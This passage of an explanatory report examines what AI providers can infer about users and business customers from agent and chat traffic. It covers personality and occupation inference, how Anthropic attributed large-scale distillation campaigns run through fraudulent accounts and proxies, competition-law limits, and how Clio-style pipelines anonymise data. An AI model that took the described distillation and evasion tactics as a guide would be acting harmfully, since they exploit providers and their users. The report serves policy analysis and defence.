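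### Personality

Personality has been harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, to place each person in one of three classes for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness). Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the best accuracy was 61%. The models did well on agreeableness and emotional stability but poorly on conscientiousness. Overall, they did better with longer chat histories.

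The most striking figure in the abstract is a 44% relative improvement over the baseline for extraversion, in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were random guessing among three equal classes, accuracy would rise from 33% to 48%, and the model would still be wrong more than half the time. Cögendez and colleagues claim only that the results are better than random in "multiple cases".

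How much a model can infer about personality seems to depend on whether people are talking about themselves. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring* tested seven commercial models on transcripts of people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's self-ratings about as well as established benchmarks do, such as ratings by others who know the person, and sometimes better. In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), the average correlation with self-ratings was 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out people's personality, and 0.22 in more natural conversation. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found almost no relation between model scores and self-ratings on some traits, such as how outgoing a person is.

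Most coding sessions contain little of this material. A provider could infer a good deal about Dana's job from her two messages about late emails, but almost nothing about whether she is agreeable. An agent that handled her private mail and calendar would have access to much more.

### How well people anticipate these inferences

Users may struggle to protect themselves because people often don't recognise what a model can infer from text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short artificial comments each and asked which attributes a model could infer from them. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes. On average, participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers, and only 8% of participants recognised it in all four comments.

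The participants were best at noticing clues to location, at 67%, and worst at occupation, at 21%. In one comment, the writer said that people respected being driven around by him more once he had turned 30, which was enough for a model to infer that he drove a taxi. Occupation is also the attribute on which Anthropic and OpenAI have published results. Ordinary users may notice less than the participants, who knew the study was about privacy and were judging other people's words.

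Wang and colleagues then asked participants to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Most people reworded the text but left the clue in place. Making the clue vaguer or more general worked much better. Even a good rewrite has limited value for an agent user, because Dana can change her own request but not the contents of the employer files that the agent opens.

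### Rare traits and repeated sessions

Suppose a provider wants to find users who work in healthcare, and they make up 1% of all users. That share is realistic, since OpenAI used persona labels to place 1% of Codex users with business accounts in healthcare and the life sciences. The provider's classifier flags 90% of healthcare workers (its sensitivity) and passes over 90% of everyone else (its specificity).

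Among a million users, 10,000 work in healthcare, and the classifier flags 9,000 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 990,000, which is 99,000 people. Only 8.3% of the 108,000 people it flags work in healthcare, even though it classifies 90% of all users correctly.

More sessions from the same account can change this. Before any evidence, the odds that a user works in healthcare are 1 to 99. A healthcare worker is nine times as likely as anyone else to trigger a flag, so each flag multiplies the odds by nine, provided that the classifier's errors in different sessions are independent:

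odds after *n* flags = (1/99) × 9ⁿ

After three flags in a row, the odds are 729 to 99, or a probability of 88%. A session without a flag divides the odds by nine.

However, the classifier's errors on one person's sessions are unlikely to be independent. Every time Dana opens the agent in the same folder, it loads the same instruction file, which mentions the two clinic chains. If the classifier mistook her for a healthcare worker on Thursday, it will probably do so again on Friday.

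The last column of the table allows for this by assuming that 5% of the people outside healthcare resemble healthcare workers so closely that the classifier flags 90% of their sessions too. For the other 95%, it flags about 6% of sessions by chance, which keeps the overall rate of false flags at 10%.

| Sessions, all flagged | In healthcare, if errors are independent | In healthcare, if 5% of other users are lookalikes |
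|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 45% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 88% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 16.8% |

There are 49,500 lookalikes and 10,000 healthcare workers, so the share who are healthcare workers cannot rise above 16.8%, however many sessions the provider adds. Extra sessions remove accidental errors but not errors that come from a user's circumstances. The provider would need other evidence, such as a job title, to tell Dana from a dentist. OpenAI's method of taking the most common label over 30 days has the same limit, because it would correct for an odd session but not for a project that gives a misleading picture of the user.

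### Labels that exist only to be counted

A provider could also label every session, add up the labels and publish a single percentage without looking at any one person's result. It is debatable whether that would count as profiling Dana.

The case that it has not starts from the fact that nobody learns anything about her. No decision depends on her label, and the percentage would hardly move if the provider deleted her session. The statistic doesn't even require the label to be right. In the healthcare example, the classifier flags 10.8% of users when the true share is 1%. If the provider knows the classifier's error rates, it can subtract the 10% rate of false flags and divide by the difference between the two flagging rates, 90% and 10%:

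(10.8% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 1%

The provider then has the correct share of healthcare workers but is wrong about most of the people it flagged. The correction is sensitive to the assumed rate of false flags, and a provider that believed this rate was 9% would estimate the share of healthcare workers at 2.2%. But it shows that a provider can know the makeup of a group without knowing much about its individual members. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a similar distinction. Its recitals describe the result of statistical processing as aggregate data that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person.

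The opposing case relies on another part of the GDPR, which defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Performance at work is the first example it gives. A model that reads Dana's transcript and rates her expertise from one to five seems to fit that definition, whatever happens to the rating afterwards. A practical objection is that a provider able to produce a percentage would only have to keep each label next to its account to produce a list of accounts.

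The published studies required some link of this kind between a user's sessions. Anthropic grouped sessions by user to calculate margins of error, and OpenAI needed a month of labels for each user to compute a persona. Both companies describe their methods as protecting privacy, and OpenAI adds that its researchers did not read the messages. A model still has to evaluate Dana's messages, even if the staff never see them.

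Dana would also find it hard to object. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that data protection law gives people rights over the data a company collects but very little protection against what the company infers. Most of Wang and colleagues' participants did not foresee the inference, and someone who doesn't foresee an inference is unlikely to ask about it.

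Whether the label amounts to a profile depends largely on how long the provider keeps it. If the provider discards the label as soon as it has been counted, what remains is hardly a profile, although a model did evaluate Dana. If the provider stores the label with her account, it has a profile of her even if nobody has opened it, because it could later use the label to choose an advertisement or tell her employer that she is a novice, without further analysis. By that standard, OpenAI's personas come closer to profiles than Anthropic's session labels do. A persona describes a user over a month, while an expertise rating describes one task, and Anthropic's sample contained fewer than two sessions per person on average.

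## What agent traffic reveals about companies and how a provider could use it

A provider can also combine all the sessions billed to one company, such as Dana's employer, and draw conclusions about the company as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published conclusions from this kind of analysis. OpenAI matched its business customers' usage to their financial results, and Anthropic traced thousands of fake accounts to Chinese AI companies that it accuses of copying its models. Both also sell products that compete with some of their customers' products, and some investors and customers worry that a provider could use this data to compete with its customers.

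### What one customer's traffic shows

A company's suppliers are among the easiest things to infer. When Dana's agent runs the tests, the error message may include the name of the service that sends the reminder emails. Other sessions will include the names of the database, cloud host and payment processor. A month of sessions by forty developers would probably reveal nearly all of the company's suppliers.

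Coding sessions also show what a company is building, often before it has told outsiders. API traffic shows how a finished product is doing. If Dana's employer sells an assistant that sends the model a request for every patient's question, requests rise and fall with the product's use. In January 2024, staff at the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, warned that a provider might infer its customers' "scale and precise growth trajectories" through its API. A private company normally shows such figures only to investors and lenders, but it can't hide them from a provider that bills it by the token.

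Sometimes a customer tells the provider its plans directly. Providers limit how many requests an account can send per minute, so a company expecting a busy launch may have to ask for a higher limit in advance.

It is harder for a provider to judge how much a customer depends on it, because it sees only its own traffic. But it can watch how the customer reacts when circumstances change. If requests halve within a day of a rival's new release, the customer evidently has a second supplier and can switch easily. If requests hardly fall after a price rise, the customer may have no good alternative, which would be useful to know when its contract comes up for renewal.

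In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) show how much OpenAI can learn about ordinary business customers. They started with weekly records of messages, active users and tokens for each organisation using ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. They added job titles and industry for 1,764 organisations. Separately, they matched accounts to US public companies, using a list compiled by people and a language model, and linked the usage to a financial database. This gave them messages per employee and active users per employee for 417 companies.

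The researchers' comparison group of companies without ChatGPT Enterprise also excluded companies in OpenAI's customer records for other products. OpenAI could therefore work out which of its products a listed US company buys and how heavily the company's staff use them. The paper reports only group results from de-identified data, and no researcher manually reviewed customers' messages for it. The researchers used a random sample of the public companies to protect commercially sensitive information about OpenAI's own business, which suggests that a full list would be valuable to a competitor.

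Such a list would still be incomplete. Chatterji and colleagues point out that their "non-adopters" may use another provider's models or access ChatGPT through personal accounts. OpenAI could easily mistake a company that had standardised on Claude for one that did not use AI.

### An invented example: inferring a product launch

Suppose forty developers at Dana's employer use a provider's coding agent. The company also sells the patients' assistant, which runs on the same provider's API. An analyst at the provider compares a typical week in June with one in September. All the figures are invented.

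| Measure | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | 400 | 640 |
| Coding sessions that call a telephone service's connector | 0 | 90 |
| Share of coding sessions spent writing new code | 35% | 60% |
| API requests from the patients' assistant | 210,000 | 225,000 |
| API requests from a newly created access key | 0 | 48,000 |
| Share of the new key's requests sent between 1 and 3 a.m. | – | 95% |

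Use of the existing assistant has barely grown, so the extra activity can't be due to an increase in patients. The developers are writing new code that involves telephone calls. The new key sends a large batch of requests every night, which is typical of automated tests. The analyst concludes that the company is building an automated receptionist to answer clinics' telephones and will launch it within about three months. All the rows come from metadata except the third, which requires a model to read the sessions.

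The same figures could have other causes, some of which involve no new product at all:

- The company is replacing its own office telephone system.
- It is testing several providers on the same questions before it renews a contract.
- It has moved existing work from a rival provider, so the activity is new only to this one.
- It is doing contract work, and the product belongs to someone else.
- A faulty program repeats a failed job every night.
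- The provider has released a better model or cut its prices, and the developers are using the agent for work they used to do by hand.
- The company is building a prototype that it will abandon.

The analyst could rule out some of these explanations by checking whether other customers' activity rose at the same time, or whether the nightly requests are identical. Others can't be ruled out from metadata. For example, a developer building an automated telephone receptionist for a client produces the same counts as one building it for their own employer.

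A provider could run the same check on all its customers. Suppose it has 10,000 business customers, and 500 of them will launch a product within three months. If the pattern appears in 60% of those 500 and in 4% of the rest, the check flags 300 companies correctly and 380 wrongly. Only 44% of the flagged companies will launch a product in that time, but the provider has narrowed 10,000 companies to 680. A single line in an instruction file, such as "pilot with two clinics in October", could settle any of those cases, so it matters a great deal who at the provider may open the content.

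### Anthropic's attribution of copying campaigns

The best-documented conclusions about single organisations concern companies that were trying to hide. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

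| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
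| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The three counts add up to about 16.6 million exchanges, which is consistent with the total, and nearly four-fifths of them came from MiniMax. The average is about 690 exchanges per account. If a typical Claude Code session has about forty actions and each action takes one request, a developer would produce 690 exchanges in about 17 sessions. Many of the accounts could therefore have looked ordinary on their own.

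Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Variations of a single prompt, harmless on its own, arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. Anthropic then linked each campaign to a laboratory through IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It says it has high confidence in all three attributions.

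The MiniMax case resembles the invented launch. Anthropic watched a competitor develop a product and react to Anthropic's own launch almost as it happened. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

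Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because Anthropic published descriptions of its evidence but no addresses, account records or logs. It also didn't say which metadata pointed to named people, though a work email address or a username would be enough. The evidence for who sent the requests is probably stronger than the evidence for why. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer who only wanted help with code might also use a fake account. The number of requests doesn't establish the purpose either, since a busy commercial product could send DeepSeek's 150,000 in a few days. The content of the prompts is better evidence. DeepSeek's requests were for Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is obviously useful as training data but not much use to someone who already has the answer.

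Anthropic's second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covered seven laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The other four laboratories were Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

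The Alibaba figure of 151 million exchanges is much higher than the one Anthropic gave in June. In a letter that Reuters saw and Euronext carried, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Even if all of those fell in May and June, Alibaba would have had to average about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach the higher figure. The reported peak makes that possible, but Anthropic may also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after the letter. Such counts depend on which accounts the provider has linked so far.

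### Companies that never dealt with Anthropic

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts.

As a result, Anthropic received the secrets of companies that had never chosen to deal with it. An engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working passwords from several major companies. An employee of a Chinese technology company, who believed the model was DeepSeek's, uploaded the specifications, organisational structure and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme. Anthropic described these cases without naming the companies, but its investigators must have examined the material closely enough to recognise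 what it was.

Anthropic can also start from a type of institution and look at what its members are working on. Its staff examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone looking for competitors' plans would search in the same way.

The seven laboratories hid behind proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts. An ordinary business customer gives its name, pays with a company card and signs in with work email addresses. If Anthropic can identify the organisations behind thousands of disguised accounts, it should have little trouble grouping an ordinary customer's traffic. The reports are weaker evidence that Anthropic could infer what a customer is planning, because the investigators were looking for a known kind of activity and could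 read the requests.

### OpenAI's account, the US government's and the denials

OpenAI made a similar accusation eleven days before Anthropic's first report. In a letter of 12 February to a US House committee, which The News quoted from Reuters, OpenAI described "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" that used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. It said the employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. The Taipei Times (2026) attributed the finding to an internal review. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had connected suspicious accounts to people at a named company.

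In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies advised providers to look for three signs that depend on simple measures of volume rather than on what anyone typed: new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company.

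The advisory is weaker confirmation than it seems. Anthropic shares its technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence. The advisory also has at least one date that is wrong or badly worded. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

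The three laboratories in the February report had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered it. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, nor did DeepSeek or its parent company about OpenAI's letter. China's commerce ministry did respond, calling the US accusations "groundless and without legal basis", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also described distillation as a common practice and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry had also rejected the charge and defended the practice in an earlier statement on Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

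Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes independent researchers who were also sceptical, pointing to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation. A provider can see from its logs that someone collected millions of answers, but it would need the laboratory's own records to know how much those answers improved the model the laboratory later released.

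### Could a provider use this knowledge to compete with its customers?

A provider that can watch a rival prepare a model could presumably watch a customer prepare a product. Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, gives the resulting risk to companies that depend on the leading models a name, in the title. The argument has four premises:

1. The provider sees its customers' traffic.
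2. It sells products that compete with theirs.
3. It is free to act on what it sees.
4. Acting on it pays.

If all four are true, a customer should expect its provider to use the customer's traffic against it, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

It is largely true that the provider sees the traffic, because it has to process every request and count tokens for billing. A customer can reduce what the provider keeps, for instance with a zero data retention contract, under which the provider normally doesn't store prompts and outputs. The customer can also run the model through another company's cloud. Neither option removes all the information, and the cloud host sees at least the volume of requests.

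AI providers sell products that compete with those of a growing number of their customers. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays an August 2026 report by The Information that Anthropic's own applications now compete directly with the core functions of Canva, a design tool that relies on leading AI models. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have begun to train their own models in response to such competition.

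The same article reports that some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its most advanced technology for its own applications. These investors have money at stake, and the danger they predict doesn't depend on customer data. A provider could withhold its best model from Canva, or copy a feature that anyone can see on Canva's website, without looking at Canva's traffic. Evidence that providers compete with their customers therefore doesn't show that they use their customers' data to do it.

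Whether a provider is free to act on what it sees depends mainly on its contracts, and the best-known promise in them covers only part of the problem. Tom Chavez, an investor who also runs a company that sells privacy software, makes this point in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (2026). OpenAI told business customers that its models "don't learn from your usage". Chavez accepts this but argues that the company does learn, because its contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its services and add features. This is Chavez's reading of the contract, and Chavez would gain if customers worried more about privacy. But the distinction between the models learning and the company learning is sound, because a ban on training doesn't stop a product manager from reading a chart of which kinds of customers are growing fastest.

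Commercial contracts also usually contain a confidentiality clause, which lets each side use the other's secrets only to carry out the contract. This clause would normally protect Dana's source code. Whether it protects the number of sessions that called a telephone connector depends on how the contract defines confidential information. OpenAI, for example, treats usage statistics as "system data", not as customer content.

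US law may add a further limit. In a 2024 post, FTC staff warned that providers which "appropriate the competitively significant information of business customers" might be competing unfairly, and that breaking a privacy promise could be illegal wherever the promise appeared, including in marketing material. The law firm Mintz (2024) read the post as a sign that the agency was determined to enforce AI companies' commitments. However, a staff post isn't a rule, and this one is cautiously worded.

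Internal access rules matter as much as contracts, and outsiders know less about them. OpenAI's researchers worked with de-identified records and automated classifiers. Anthropic's investigators, who were looking for fraud and misuse, traced accounts to individuals and studied sensitive material. Both approaches may be reasonable for their purposes. A customer most needs to know whether the people who plan new products can see either kind of result with the customer's name attached, or for a group so small that the customer's identity is obvious.

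A provider that could tell from agent traffic which customers' products were growing fastest could choose its next market with less risk and time its own launch to come first. But much of this information is available elsewhere. Successful companies publish customer numbers, raise money and advertise for staff, and the provider can try their products. Traffic data is most useful for products that nobody has announced yet, but inferences about those products are also the most likely to be wrong.

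Misuse could cost the providers a lot of money. API sales remain a core source of revenue for both companies, worth billions of dollars, according to the Wallstreetcn article, which puts Anthropic's total revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at about $11.5 billion. Customers are already reacting to the possibility of misuse. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* describes large firms that have started to demand new guarantees or cut back their use of the models. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking at open models, which they can run on their own machines. A proven case of misuse would presumably speed up this shift.

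However, a provider would face those consequences mostly if someone found out. A customer that sees its provider launch a similar product cannot tell whether the idea came from the customer's traffic, public information or the provider's own staff. A provider also has less reason to hold back as its own applications bring in a larger share of its revenue, so the fourth premise could become true in a few years even if it is false today.

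### Evidence of actual use

Chavez's main example is a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and were the subject of a famous unsolved problem with a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent most of a year on the problem with AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. By August 2026 they had a key result, which they kept quiet while writing it up. On 7 September, Buckmaster posted the results and said word of the progress had leaked. OpenAI announced its own solution the next day.

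OpenAI said it had put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem because of rumours of a breakthrough. At first it would not rule out that its models had improved partly through de-identified data from the pair's sessions. Two days later, it said an internal review had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have played any part.

Chavez suggests that the timing is suspicious, but also argues that the rumour alone did the damage, because knowing where someone is looking is worth almost as much as what they find. Even if OpenAI's account is right and no provider used traffic data, the episode shows how valuable a small hint about a customer's direction can be, and usage data could supply such hints. It also shows how hard these disputes are for outsiders to settle, since OpenAI's own review cleared the company.

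The clearest documented use of traffic against commercial rivals is Anthropic's response to the copying campaigns. It banned accounts, passed technical indicators to other AI companies and governments, and changed its models to make their outputs less useful for training. It also used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which would hold back the same competitors. Anthropic acted openly, against companies that it says had broken its terms. The case shows that a provider can gain a competitive advantage from what it learns from traffic, but it doesn't show that any provider has used traffic this way against a customer that followed the rules. Neither Chavez nor the investors' warnings identify a product that a provider built from a particular customer's traffic.

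### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon faced a very similar accusation about its online marketplace, where it sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. In 2020, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data about these sellers to develop Amazon's own-brand products. Amazon's policy barred employees from using data about an individual seller but allowed aggregated data, which could cover a product with as few as two sellers. In one case, employees had looked at sales of a car-boot organiser, almost all of which came from one small company. Amazon said that using an individual seller's data in this way would break its rules, and it opened an internal investigation.

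The European Commission had begun its own investigation in 2019. In November 2020, it took the preliminary view that Amazon was breaking EU competition law. It found that Amazon's retail staff had access to large amounts of non-public seller data, including orders, revenue and visits to sellers' offers, and that this data flowed directly into automated systems. Amazon could then focus on the best-selling products and adjust its own offers, while sellers took the risk of finding out what people wanted to buy. The case relied on Amazon's dominance in marketplace services in France and Germany, its largest EU markets.

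Amazon disagreed, but by July 2022 it had offered commitments, which the Commission accepted and made legally binding in December. Amazon promised that neither its employees nor its automated tools would use non-public data about independent sellers' activities in its competing retail business, including for its own-brand goods. The Commission closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law.

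AI providers are most like Amazon in their motive and access, since both supply a service that other businesses need, see how those businesses use it, and sell competing products. The AI case is more worrying for customers because a provider of coding agents can see a product being built, while Amazon saw how it sold once it was on the market. It is less worrying in that a rise in coding sessions shows that a company hopes people will want its product but, unlike sales figures, doesn't prove that they do. Customers can also send the same request to a different model more easily than sellers can find another marketplace with Amazon's customers, although a company that has built its product around one model may find switching slow.

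### Whether Article 6(2) covers AI providers

The EU turned the principle behind the Amazon case into a general rule in the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that regulates very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(2) forbids a gatekeeper to compete with its business users by using non-public data that those businesses, or their customers, generate on its platform. The definition includes "aggregated and non-aggregated" data, and data that the gatekeeper can infer from the businesses' activities. The ban applies to the gatekeeper as a whole, so the company can't avoid it by moving the analysis to a department that sells nothing.

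If this wording applied to an AI provider, it would cover nearly everything in the invented example. The provider would not be allowed to use the September figures to plan a rival telephone receptionist, even if the analyst had read no prompts and had first combined the company's figures with those of others.

However, the article doesn't apply to AI providers as such. The Act covers a fixed list of "core platform services", which includes marketplaces, search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models or their APIs. For the article to apply, the Commission must also designate the company as a gatekeeper for a particular service. By the end of 2025 it had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the designations was for cloud computing or a virtual assistant.

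The rule could reach further without a change in the law if the Commission classified a chatbot as either a virtual assistant or a search engine and designated its provider. Designation usually requires at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Designating a chatbot would not automatically cover the same company's API, which most of the business customers with competing products use.

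The other way is through cloud computing. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers, even though they didn't meet the usual thresholds. Both host AI models for business customers. If either were designated, Article 6(2) could cover data from those customers' agents, at least where the model is part of the cloud service. The obligation would apply to Amazon or Microsoft, but not to a company such as Anthropic whose model they host.

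Without a designation, a European customer has to rely on its contract or on the general competition law that the Commission used against Amazon. That law prohibits abuse of a dominant position, so the customer or the Commission would first have to show that the provider dominates a market. That would be considerably harder than it was for Amazon's marketplace in Germany, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several makers of open models compete for the same customers.

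## How sessions are turned into statistics and whether these can be traced back to people

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained how they turn large sets of complete transcripts into published figures, such as the share of sessions in which people fix broken code. At both companies, language models rather than staff read the transcripts, and minimum group sizes limit what researchers can see. In a 2026 audit, outside privacy specialists could not identify anyone from the statistics Anthropic had released. But other researchers extracted medical details from a copy of Anthropic's system by planting their own chats in it.

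### Anthropic Insights, step by step

Anthropic Insights, called Clio until 2026, groups similar conversations into clusters and reports only a description and a count for each cluster. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's design and includes most of its prompts.

The process starts with a random sample. Anthropic can pick conversations directly, which gives each one the same chance of selection, or it can pick single model outputs and keep the conversation around each. The second method over-represents long conversations, so an agent session with 400 model outputs would be about a hundred times as likely to enter the sample as one with four. Anthropic can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

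Next, a model answers a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each conversation. A typical question is what the user wants the assistant to do. In the 2024 version, a small model answered in at most two sentences and had instructions to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. Anthropic sets the number of clusters and keeps it secret, because people who abuse Claude could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would form its own cluster.

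A larger model writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It works from 50 answers picked at random inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the description fits this cluster and not its neighbours. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A minimum number of conversations would not be enough, because one busy account could meet it alone. Finally, a model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that reveal too much. A score of 3 passes and means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

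The table shows invented results for Dana's session at each of these steps. Dana is assumed to have used a personal account, because Anthropic left business and API customers out of the research it published in 2024.

| Step | Result for Dana's session |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The session happens to enter the sample |
| Question about the user's request | "The user asked for help fixing reminder emails that went out an hour late after a clock change." |
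| Grouping | The answer joins 600 others about dates, times and scheduled jobs |
| Description | "Debug time zone and scheduling errors in software" |
| Minimum size | 600 conversations from 540 accounts, enough to keep |
| Privacy check | 5 out of 5 |

The model should leave out the names of the two clinic chains when it answers the question about Dana's request. Every later step uses that short answer instead of the transcript, so a detail can reach the published description only if the model includes it in the answer.

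Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the whole process on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. At that price, a provider could afford to label every session it receives.

### The 2024 tests and what has changed since

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It assigned 84% correctly in a second set about harmful subjects. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, they found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

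To measure privacy, Anthropic ran its automated scorer on 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the summary step, the share fell to about 1.5%. Nearly all the finished cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

These figures depend on the scorer, which is a Claude model. Anthropic tested it on 1,237 clean descriptions, after adding fictional private details such as names, addresses and financial information to about half of them. The scorer judged 98% correctly, but the test gives little evidence of whether it can recognize combinations of ordinary facts, such as an age, a symptom and a disease, that identify a person only to someone who already knows part of the story.

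The tool's uses have changed more than its basic design. In 2024, Anthropic mostly used it to find out what conversations were about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applied it to almost 1.5 million interactions from one week in December 2025, and used classifiers to judge whether Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Researchers outside Anthropic have also begun to write questions for the tool.

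Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using the 2024 accuracy figures to support results of this newer kind, because the original tests covered only topics. If asked to find a problem in every conversation, the tool will find one, however minor. It also tends to exaggerate, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data give different clusters. The tool assigns each conversation to only one topic, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories over open-ended clusters.

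### How OpenAI counted ChatGPT use

OpenAI used fixed categories from the start. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. It excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of model training or said they were under 18.

An internal tool called Privacy Filter first removed personal details from the messages. Models then labelled each message in five ways: whether it was for work, what it was about, what kind of output the user wanted, which type of work activity it matched, and whether the user seemed satisfied. The most detailed set of labels had 333 options. The models also received up to ten earlier messages, since a request such as "10 more" is unclear without context. No researcher read the messages. OpenAI tested most of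 the labels against human judgment on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them.

A model that must choose labels from a fixed list can't include a customer's name in its answer, as a model writing free descriptions might. But with a fixed list, OpenAI can count only the activities someone thought to include, while Anthropic's clusters can reveal uses nobody expected.

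OpenAI also wanted to compare users by job and education, which their messages don't reliably reveal. An outside vendor obtained public information about the employment and education of roughly 130,000 users. The researchers analysed it in a data clean room, an environment that combines two parties' data without letting either party view or export the other's records. A committee of six co-authors and the data partner had to approve each query, and the partner allowed only results that covered at least 100 users. If the sample had 99 anaesthesiologists, the results would omit them or include them in a broader group, such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted the dataset when the study ended.

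The clean room kept individual records away from the researchers, but making a table of ChatGPT use by occupation still required matching individual accounts to individual people's work histories.

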